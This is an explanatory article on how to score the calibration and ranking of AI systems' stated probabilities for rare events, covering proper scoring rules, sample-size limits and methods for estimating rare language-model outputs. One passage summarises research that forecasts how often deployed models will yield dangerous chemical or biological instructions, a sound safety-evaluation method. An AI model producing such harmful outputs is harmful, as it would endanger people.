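# Scoring the Calibration and Ranking of AI Confidence over Rare Outcomes

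## Calibration, scoring and ranking, and why rare outcomes strain them

AI systems attach probabilities to much of what they output. A language model asked whether a particular bank will fail this year may answer "about 1 in 1,000". The same model, asked who signed a treaty, may add that it is 99.9% sure of its answer. Both numbers are *stated confidence*, the probability an AI system gives, in words or digits, that an event will happen or that a claim or answer is right. Meteorologists and statisticians worked out long ago how to grade such numbers, and their methods work well for frequent events. They work much less well for *rare outcomes*, those with a probability of about 1 in 100 or less, because an ordinary set of test questions contains few or no cases of them.

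People already consult AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three AI forecasting companies alongside those of human experts. On ordinary questions, AI forecasters have more or less caught up with humans. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. A near-tie in average tournament scores doesn't show how well either group forecasts 1-in-1,000 events, because so few of them happen in any tournament.

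### Ten events in ten thousand questions

If 10,000 yes/no questions each ask about a different event, and the events are independent and each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, about ten of the events will happen. The count will vary between such sets of questions, but it will be between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. The *base rate* of a set is the share of its questions on which the event happened, so here it will be close to 0.001. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but assuming them here shows how a score behaves even when the right answer is known.

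The same example applies to a system's confidence in its answers. If a system answers 10,000 factual questions with 99.9% confidence in each, it is claiming that errors are rare and that about ten of its answers are wrong. If twenty are wrong, its confidence should have been 99.8%, which looks almost identical to 99.9% but means twice the error rate.

Actual systems miss by far more than that. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question-answering, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but about 82% of them were right. The error rate was therefore about 18%, nine times the roughly 2% implied by its stated confidence.

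It may seem that a chance of 1 in 1,000, let alone one much smaller, is too slight to bother with. That depends on how often the chance recurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can turn a language model's low-probability outputs into eventual certainties. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing some harmful text in reply to a query, ten million independent queries will produce it about ten times. (The probability in that case describes the model's behaviour and is no statement by the model, but the arithmetic is the same.)

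Good stated probabilities have two properties that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 1% of the events given a 1% probability should happen. *Discrimination* is the degree to which events that happen receive higher probabilities than events that do not.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, and that about 30% of the events given 0.7 should not happen. Similarly, one bank failing after a forecast of 1 in 1,000 does not refute the forecast, but ten failures among a hundred independent banks given that forecast would be very strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

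A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and graded only their stated confidence. It found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Scores that reward an honest report

Counting how often a forecaster is right is useless for grading it on rare outcomes. Systems that state a probability of 0, 0.001, 0.01 or even 0.4 for every one of the 10,000 events all lean towards "no", so all are right about 99.9% of the time. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, makes the more general point that forecasts can pick the same likeliest outcome but assign it very different probabilities.

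Scoring forecasts by the plain distance between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) penalises honest forecasts of unlikely events. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, includes an exercise to show that for any event less likely than not, a forecaster minimises the expected distance by stating 0. On the 10,000 questions, a system that honestly states 0.001 has an expected average miss of 0.001998, almost twice the 0.001 expected for a system that states 0.

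A *proper scoring rule* removes this temptation. It is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Two such rules dominate the field. The *Brier score* goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the U.S. Weather Bureau. Gneiting credits the *log score* to a 1952 paper by Good. Write q for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then:

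Brier score = (q − y)²

Log score = −log q if the event happens, and −log(1 − q) if it does not

scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software library for grading forecasts, gives both in this form, as losses, so that lower is better. A forecaster's result is its average score over all the questions.

Two lines of algebra show that the Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose the event has probability p and the forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; otherwise the score is q². So:

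Expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty in the event itself, and the reported probability can't change it. The second term is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p.

*Proper Scoring Rules* treats two meanings of p in separate exercises. If p is what the forecaster believes, the forecaster expects a worse score from reporting any other number. If p is the real probability, a forecaster who knows p will, over a long run, outscore one who has it wrong. An AI system can misreport what it believes, and it can also believe the wrong probability. *AlphaBet* accordingly separates an "information gap", which arises when the system has not gathered all the evidence available at the time, from a "reporting gap" between the best forecast on the evidence it did gather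 and the number it stated.

Now take three systems that answer all 10,000 questions with the same number. The formula gives their expected scores directly.

| Probability the system always states | Expected Brier score per question | Expected total over 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001000 | 10.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 9.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.001080 | 10.80 |

The correct system scores best, as it must, but the margins are very small. The system that states 0 treats 10,000 possible events as impossible when about ten of them happen, yet it scores only 0.000001 worse per question. The system that states 0.01 predicts a hundred events where ten occur, and scores 0.000081 worse. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between q and p, which is tiny when both numbers are tiny, however large the ratio between them. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalises a tenfold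 error quite differently.

All three scores would also look excellent to a reader who did not know the base rate. Stating 0.5 for every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of questions. These systems score about 0.001, even though the one that always states 0 uses no information about any of the events. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare.

The base rate also helps in interpreting bad scores. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, the observed success rate was 0.103, and the Brier score was 0.351. Stating 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, and stating the base rate every time about 0.092. The model's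 estimates were therefore worse than an uninformative 0.5, at least on problems it had picked for being promising.

### Calibrated forecasts that rank nothing

On the 10,000 questions, the system that always states 0.001 has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because it gives the same probability to events that happen and events that do not. No system could do better in this example, because the events are all equally likely.

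In a slightly different example, the questions are about 10,000 banks, of which 1,000 are shaky, with a 0.91% chance of failing, and 9,000 are sound, with a 0.01% chance. The expected number of failures is still ten. A system that states 0.1% for every bank remains calibrated, because it predicts ten failures and about ten occur, but it doesn't help anyone tell which banks to worry about. A second system states 0.91% for the shaky banks and 0.01% for the sound ones, so it is calibrated and also discriminates between them. A third system states 90% for the shaky banks and 10% for the sound ones. It ranks the banks in the same order as the second system but is badly calibrated, because it predicts 1,800 failures.

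The expected Brier scores of these three are 0.000999, 0.000992 and 0.0893. The last system's wild exaggeration makes its score much worse, but telling shaky banks from sound ones, surely the most valuable thing a forecaster could do here, improves the score by only 0.000007.

Models commonly rank cases well but assign them inaccurate probabilities. *Algorithmic Monitoring* (2026), a paper on forecasting market stress, notes that flexible classifiers can have this problem. The standard remedy is to use held-out data to fit a correction that maps the classifier's scores to sensible probabilities. With only ten events in that data, the correction would be mostly guesswork at the low end of the probability range.

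Researchers usually report calibration and discrimination separately. For calibration, they often use the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of forecasts, weighted by group size. Rare events make the ECE's weaknesses worse. For discrimination, researchers use the *AUC*, which compares each event that happened with each one that did not and gives the share of pairs in which the event that happened got the higher probability. Ties count as half, so the system that states 0.1% for every bank has an AUC of one half.

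The two measures can favour different systems even when the systems differ very little. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared language models trained on questions from resolved news events that differed only in which of five strictly proper scoring rules supplied the training reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and the best AUC, while the model trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest ECE. In theory all five rules reward the same honest report, but after a finite amount of training they produced different forecasters.

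### What rarity takes away

Rarity causes three difficulties, and the most basic is that there are **few events to count**. ConfidenceBench's 200 questions are a reasonable number for comparing models that claim 70% or 90%. But if 200 events each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens. In that case, we cannot use the data to distinguish a system that states 0.001 from one that states 0.0001 or 0.

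Even ten events in ten thousand may provide less evidence than their number suggests, because real events are rarely independent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses why top forecasters, human and AI, have kept underestimating AI progress. One reply is that AI capabilities rise together, so a long list of missed forecasts may amount to a single large miss. Bank failures are also correlated, so ten failures in one financial crisis are much weaker evidence of a forecaster's calibration than ten failures scattered over thirty years.

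The **differences in score are also tiny**. On 10,000 questions, one event more or less changes the average Brier score by about 0.0001, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the three constant systems. If the three were tested on separate sets of questions, the differences between their scores would mostly be due to luck.

Testing the systems on the same questions helps a great deal, because they all face the same outcomes, but the set must be very large. On 10,000 shared questions, the system that states 0 beats the perfectly informed one only if fewer than five events happen, which has a chance of about 3%. On 1,000 shared questions, it wins whenever no event happens, which has a chance of 37%. That is too often for the test to be reliable, and 1,000 resolved questions is already a lot to collect.

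More data cannot help with **claims that will never be resolved**, because both formulas need an outcome y. Astral Codex Ten observes that forecasting research has to stick to short-term questions because scientists do not want to wait fifty years for a result. It adds that some questions have no observable answer even in principle, such as how the economy would have fared under the candidate who lost an election.

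Forecasts of rare outcomes are especially often difficult to score. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of some catastrophe before 2100 at 1 in 1,000. There will be only one outcome, decades from now, and it will very probably be "no", as it would be if the chance were 1 in 100,000. Until then, the forecast can't be scored, and any check on the number has to come from somewhere else, such as a comparable case in which someone can calculate the probability.

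## Assembling questions on which rare outcomes can be scored

An evaluator can grade a stated probability by waiting to see whether the event happens, or by comparing it with a *reference probability*, which comes from a calculation or an independent estimate. The choice matters for rare outcomes because it takes thousands of yes/no results to tell a good forecast of 1 in 1,000 from a bad one, but only one question if the evaluator already knows the true probability.

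### Where the answers come from

AI forecasting benchmarks mostly ask about future events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes live questions from Kalshi, a market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Nobody knows the answers when the models forecast, so no model can have learned them in training. People also want forecasts of future events. But each event gives only one yes-or-no outcome, and the forecast can't be scored until that outcome is known.

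Market prices offer a comparison in the meantime, since a contract that costs 80 cents and pays a dollar implies a probability of about 80%. But a price is only the traders' collective opinion. In Prophet Arena, the market's expected calibration error was 0.069, compared with 0.042 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Some probabilities follow from arithmetic or logic. The chance that a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and a contradiction is certainly false. An evaluator can write any number of coin questions, make the answers as small as they like, and grade the replies immediately. Changing the details, such as using a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answer. These questions test whether a system can calculate and state a small probability, but not whether it knows how often real events such as bank failures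 occur.

Computer simulations can supply reference probabilities for situations that are too complicated to calculate. An evaluator might write a program for a small banking system with random shocks, describe its starting state to the AI system, and ask for the chance that a particular bank fails. The evaluator can then estimate the reference probability by running the program many times and counting how often that bank fails. The relative error of this estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so a million runs of a 1-in-1,000 event yield about a thousand failures and an error of about 3%. This probability applies only to the simulated bank, so an AI system could do well on the simulation and badly on real banks if they fail for reasons that the programmer left out.

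Repetition also stops working when the event is rare enough. A million runs will almost certainly contain no case of a 1-in-a-billion event, so the evaluator needs a better way to sample.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, worked on this problem with small language models of one, two and four layers. They fed each model random strings of tokens (words and word fragments) and asked how often it would output a particular token next. The model always output the token it scored highest, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They used eight kinds of input, including random English words, Python code and hexadecimal characters. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

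Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to work. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would turn up 0.66 times on average, so about half of all sets of 65,536 runs would miss it. At 10⁻⁹, only about one set in 15,000 would include the token. The estimate is therefore usually zero, and as Wu and Hilton point out, with an estimate of zero there is no way to tell 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

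To estimate the true probabilities, they used far more computation, with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs. The estimates for the rarest tokens are still uncertain, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ will turn up only about four times in that many runs. Its measured probability could easily be off by half.

*Importance sampling* gets round the shortage of hits by drawing inputs from a different distribution, under which the rare output is much more common, and then correcting for the change. Write f(x) for the probability of an input x under the original distribution and g(x) for its probability under the new one. Then:

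Probability of the rare output = average of f(x)/g(x) × hit(x), over inputs drawn from g

hit(x) is 1 if the input produces the rare output and 0 otherwise. The ratio f(x)/g(x) gives less weight to inputs that the new distribution has made artificially common.

For example, a fair coin takes about a million attempts at twenty flips to land heads all twenty times. A biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time does so in about 122 of every thousand attempts. Twenty heads is 0.5²⁰/0.9²⁰, or 0.0000078, times as likely with the fair coin as with the biased one, so each success counts as 0.0000078 instead of 1. Adding up these values and dividing by a thousand gives about 0.00000095, which is the correct probability of 1 in 1,048,576.

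With a language model, the hard part is finding the equivalent of the biased coin. One of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods raises the probability of each input token according to how much, on average, it pushes the model towards the target, treating positions in the input as independent. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs and favours those on which the target scores highly, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together. The walk did better on the larger models. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the truth, where lower is better. On the four-layer model, the walk averaged 1.48, while the best single constant, which does about as well as plain sampling can, scored 2.62.

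Importance sampling still requires finding inputs that produce the output, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular result is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They therefore also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolating into its tail, but importance sampling performed better in their experiments.

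*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, and instead tries breaking the rare event into steps. Twenty heads in a row is a one-in-a-million event, but after nineteen heads, the twentieth has a one-in-two chance. *Multilevel splitting* estimates a series of such conditional probabilities and multiplies them together. At each level, it discards the samples that fall short, copies the rest, and varies the copies before the next level. The paper applies this to the model's internal activations, which change smoothly, unlike input text. Its method had lower bias than the best earlier activation-based method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. However, the new method samples from a fitted approximation of the activations, and any error in that approximation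 carries over into the estimate.

Both papers grade estimation methods rather than an AI system's stated confidence, but their results could supply reference probabilities for scoring that confidence. An evaluator could ask a system how often the four-layer model outputs a certain token after random English words, then compare the answer with the frequency measured over 4.3 billion runs. Such questions would be rather artificial. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long stretches of text or actions in the world, not single tokens.

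### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses these more worrying behaviours. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries but want to know whether any of the billions that users later send will produce, say, instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

A query that fails to produce the behaviour once may still produce it occasionally, so the researchers give each query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is producing a fixed piece of text, they can calculate this without sampling by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers study how the highest value grows with the number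 of queries.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, s = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the tails of many distributions settle into one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel shape, there is a straight-line relationship in the tail:

log(1/n) = a·s + b

Here, s is the score that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

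The line implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. As an invented example, suppose the top elicitation probability is 0.0001 for a hundred queries and 0.001 for a thousand. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives a top probability of 0.0056 for 10,000 queries and 0.021 for 100,000. The line therefore predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than 0.1% of the time.

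For comparison, the researchers also forecast with a *log-normal fit*, which assumes that the scores of all the queries follow a bell curve. Most of the data lie in the middle of the curve, so a small misfit there can cause an enormous error in the tail. The researchers tested both methods on harmful instructions for 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast that is too high or too low by a factor of ten.

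| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in a large deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line did best in every comparison, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the remaining 28% must have missed by at least three and a half powers of ten on average to produce an error that large. Results were better in some settings. For example, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The direction of the errors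 also matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

These forecasts are therefore rough reference probabilities. Because they may be off by a factor of 50, they cannot show that a stated 1 in 1,000 should have been 1 in 100. They could still expose a system that calls a behaviour practically impossible when the forecast is 2%. Jones and colleagues also note that ten data points make the line sensitive to which queries are in the test, and that they assumed real users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. An adversary who adapts to the model would break that assumption.

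### How many questions it takes

Real events usually have no reference probability, so the evaluator has to count how often they happen. Suppose n independent questions all resolve "no". If each event had probability p, the chance of this result was (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher probability would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence.

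Putting an upper bound of 1 in 100 on a probability therefore takes about 300 questions on which the event doesn't happen. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the events have different probabilities, the bound applies to their average, and a few of them could be much more likely than the bound.

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that no event happens. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 questions will contain three events on average and will contain none only 5% of the time. The true probability has to be much lower for the test to have a good chance of success. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no event in 30,000 questions is 74%. A single event raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 47,000 questions to reach the same bound of 1 in 10,000.

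A run without events is also one-sided evidence, because it can show that a stated probability was too high but not that it was too low. If the event occurs on none of 30,000 questions, that refutes a forecast of 1 in 100 as far too high, but it fits forecasts of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion about equally well.

Questions that depend on one another make matters worse. Suppose the 30,000 questions concern 100 banks in each of 300 countries, and that in any country either all the banks fail or none do. There are then only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Real banks are less tightly linked than this. If questions come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have correlation r, the average outcome is about as uncertain as it would be with this many independent questions:

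Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Prophet Arena shows how much this can matter. Its 72,136 yes/no questions belong to only 1,367 broader events, about 53 questions for each. If the questions were all independent, a run without events would bound the average probability at 1 in 24,000. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, the effective number would be about 11,700, and with perfect correlation it would be 1,367, which gives a bound of 1 in 456. (The formula describes the spread of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no events at all.)

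Some groups are linked in the opposite way. One of Prophet Arena's events, the winner of the 2025–26 NBA championship, has a separate question for each team. Exactly one team will win, so the group's base rate is fixed in advance, and the probabilities can be checked only against which team wins.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't add outcomes either. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* took five forecasts from each model on 965 questions, giving 4,825 forecast-outcome pairs per model but only 965 outcomes. To measure the uncertainty in its results, the study sensibly resampled whole questions, keeping each question's five forecasts together.

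### Why the questions must come before the outcomes

Grading forecasters only on the events that occurred favors high forecasts, even badly calibrated ones. Among the 10,000 questions with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, about ten events occur. On those ten, a system that always forecasts 90% has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01, while the calibrated system, which always forecasts 0.1%, scores 0.998, close to the worst possible score of 1. The order reverses on all 10,000 questions, where the system that always forecasts 90% scores 0.809 and the calibrated one scores 0.000999.

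*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and showed how it arises in public life. After a disaster, people ask who predicted it, and hardly anyone checks how often the same forecasters predicted disasters that never came. The consequences can be serious. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

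The underlying trouble is that a score stops being proper if its weight depends on the outcome. Suppose an evaluator gives weight w to events that happen and weight v to events that do not. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and states q expects this weighted Brier score:

w·p(1 − q)² + v·(1 − p)q²

The expected penalty is lowest when the reported probability is q = wp / (wp + v(1 − p)), where p is the event's true probability and w and v are the weights on events that happened and events that didn't. With equal weights, the best report is p, as it should be. If only events that happened are scored, v is 0 and the best report is 100%, however unlikely the event.

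The same formula covers the milder and more common practice of dropping some of the non-events. Suppose an evaluator keeps all ten events but only 100 of the 9,990 non-events. The best report for a 1-in-1,000 event is then about 9%, so an honest forecaster who reports 0.1% will look badly overconfident that the event won't happen. An evaluator who knows what fraction of the non-events was kept can correct for this by counting each remaining one 99.9 times. This is the importance sampling correction again, applied to questions instead of inputs.

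Lerch and colleagues used simulations to show that forecasts of quantities have the same problem. In each of 10,000 cases, the outcome was a signal plus random noise, and outcomes overall had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knew the signal and the spread of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution. The "extremist" knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast, a very large bias. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error and log score (here the negative logarithm of the probability density at the outcome), first on all cases and then on outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%. Lower is better for both scores.

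| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extremes. This happens only when outcomes are hard to predict, as many rare events are. In the simulation, the signal accounted for a third of the variation. When it accounted for nearly all the variation, the perfect forecaster was best on the extremes too.

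Real forecasts can show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to mid-2011. Over the whole period, a model whose parameters and volatility could change over time beat a simpler one, with a log score of 0.833 against 1.044 (lower is better) for forecasts of the current quarter. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model did better, scoring 1.626 against 2.016, so anyone who looked only at those quarters would have picked the model that did worse overall.

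Evaluators can still concentrate on rare outcomes, as long as they select questions by something other than the outcome. They can choose a subject in which most events are unlikely, or take all the questions to which a system gave a probability below 1% and count how many of the events happened. Some proper scoring rules also emphasise extremes, and Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster again ranked first under these rules. But when no observation falls in the extreme region, these rules can give the better score to whichever forecast gave that region the lower probability, even if it was the worse forecast.

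Evaluators can also select on outcomes by accident. Prophet Arena's published results cover events that resolved before 11 October 2025. This cutoff does not bias the selection of events with fixed dates, such as basketball games, and 76% of the events were in sports. But a question such as "Will this bank fail before 2030?" can resolve "yes" as soon as the bank fails, and "no" only in 2030. A set limited to questions that have already resolved will therefore contain too many "yes" answers to questions of this type. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the list of questions in advance and waiting for all of them to reach their closing dates.

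### What current forecasting sets can reveal

Most events in current forecasting sets are not rare. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* drew its questions from news stories between July 2024 and January 2026. The base rate was 27.0% in the 7,076 training questions and 28.5% in the 965 test questions. About 275 of the test events happened, which is enough to compare forecasts of 20% with those of 40%.

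A set like this may well include some very unlikely events, but probably too few to test small probabilities properly. Even if all 965 test questions were about very unlikely events and none of them happened, the upper bound on their average probability would still be about 1 in 320.

A few hundred questions can reveal gross overconfidence in a system that assigns near-zero probabilities too often, but confirming that its 1-in-1,000 forecasts are right takes many thousands. For example, if a system gives 0.1% to each of 100 independent events and two of them happen, either its probabilities are too low or the test produced a result that should occur only about once in 200 such tests.

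Standard ways of summarising the results hide some of the evidence in these sets. Both Prophet Arena and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* measure calibration in bins, and the lowest bin runs from 0 to 10%. Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model they tested, was almost always right in the lowest and highest bins. But a forecast of 0.1% that should have been 1% would hardly show up in a bin that wide. Prophet Arena also averages Brier scores within each event before averaging across events, so a championship with thirty long shots counts no more than a game with two possible winners.

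The training procedure can discard small probabilities as well. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* rounded every forecast below 0.001 up to 0.001 before computing the reward. This *floor*, the smallest probability that a scoring program or answer format accepts, keeps the log score from becoming infinite. It also gave a model in training the same reward for a forecast of 1 in a million as for one of 1 in 1,000.

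## Getting an AI system to state a very small probability

An evaluator can grade only the numbers that an AI system gives, and answers like "very unlikely" or "under 1%" are too vague because they could mean either 1 in 200 or 1 in 200,000. Getting a usable number takes five steps: fixing the event and its deadline, choosing an answer format, setting a minimum probability, asking several times, and combining the answers. The format needs the most care, because changing how a question is asked has changed people's answers by a factor of several hundred thousand.

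### Fixing the event and the deadline

The question "Will this bank fail?" doesn't specify what counts as failure or by when it must happen. A bank with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year has about a 1-in-100 chance of failing within ten years, so two systems that agree about the bank could give answers ten times apart if they assumed different deadlines. "Will a regulator close this bank by 31 December 2027?" is much better, although it should also specify whether a rescue by another bank counts as a closure.

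Definitions can matter even more for extreme events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, a tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 80 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. The extinction questions were about the world's population falling to about 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo wrote that many forecasters had probably estimated the chance of losing 99% to 99.99% instead, and that a 99.99994% loss was much less likely.

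*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests breaking a compound event into a tree of conditional steps, so that forecasters reach very small probabilities gradually. For a bank failure, the steps might be a default by the bank's largest borrower (1 in 50), losses that then wipe out its capital (1 in 10), and no rescue after that (1 in 2), which multiply to 1 in 1,000. A system may well judge 1 in 10 better than 1 in 1,000. But errors multiply too, so if each of the three estimates is double what it should be, the product is eight times what it should be. If the tree leaves out another way for the bank to fail, the product will be too low an estimate of its chance of failing.

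Karger and his co-authors also recommend checking whether forecasts are consistent with one another. A war in the next three years can't be less likely than a war next year, and an evaluator can check an AI system for that mistake without waiting to see whether a war happens.

### Percentages, "1 in n" and comparisons

Tests of AI confidence commonly ask for a percentage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), for example, has models convert each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into a number between 0 and 100. Percentages are familiar and suit ordinary events, but a model that answers in whole numbers can't express a probability between 0 and 1 in 100. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models revise probabilities when they learn something new, allows decimals. That removes the limit but makes it easy to confuse percentages with probabilities, since 0.0001% is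 1 in a million and a probability of 0.0001 is 1 in 10,000.

Asking for "1 in n" avoids the strings of zeros in small decimals, and n can be as large as necessary. The format works badly for likely events, since no whole number n gives a probability between 1/2 and 1, but that hardly matters for rare outcomes. A more serious worry is that people treat equivalent notations differently. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson had participants convert proportions below 1% between relative frequencies, decimals and displays of dots, and found biases in conversion as well as in perception and response.

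Another option is to ask for the order of magnitude first. Stan Pinsent, who also replied to FRI's request for advice, proposed asking whether the chance lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrowing the range. The respondent then settles the number of zeros, which matters most, before choosing the digits. The list of ranges may influence the answer, though. A list that stops at 1 in 10,000 rules out anything smaller, and one that continues to 1 in a trillion may make 1 in 10,000 look high.

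FRI suggested comparing the event with a risk of known size, such as being struck by lightning, and asking only which is likelier. A series of such comparisons can narrow down a probability quickly. Suppose the chance lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 billion, a range of nine powers of ten. Comparing the event with one in the middle of the range, counted in powers of ten, cuts the range in half. After four comparisons, the highest and lowest remaining values differ by less than a factor of four. One wrong answer early on would spoil the result, so it makes sense to repeat the first comparisons. For AI systems, runs of coin tosses would make convenient comparisons.

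*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director, includes an example of a comparison improving someone's estimate of a very small probability. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her that the chance of being killed by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was around 1 in 50,000. Karger cautioned that nobody yet knew whether such comparisons help on average.

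### The same people, asked differently

FRI also put its extinction questions to the public in a survey of 912 college graduates. According to its tournament report, their median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

FRI then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million.

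The examples may have pulled the answers down, so the smaller numbers aren't necessarily more carefully considered than the percentages. In a follow-up, FRI removed the lowest examples, and Karger reports that several respondents picked the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. The surveys show that the question strongly affects the answer, but they can't show which question gets closer to the truth because nobody can score either set of answers.

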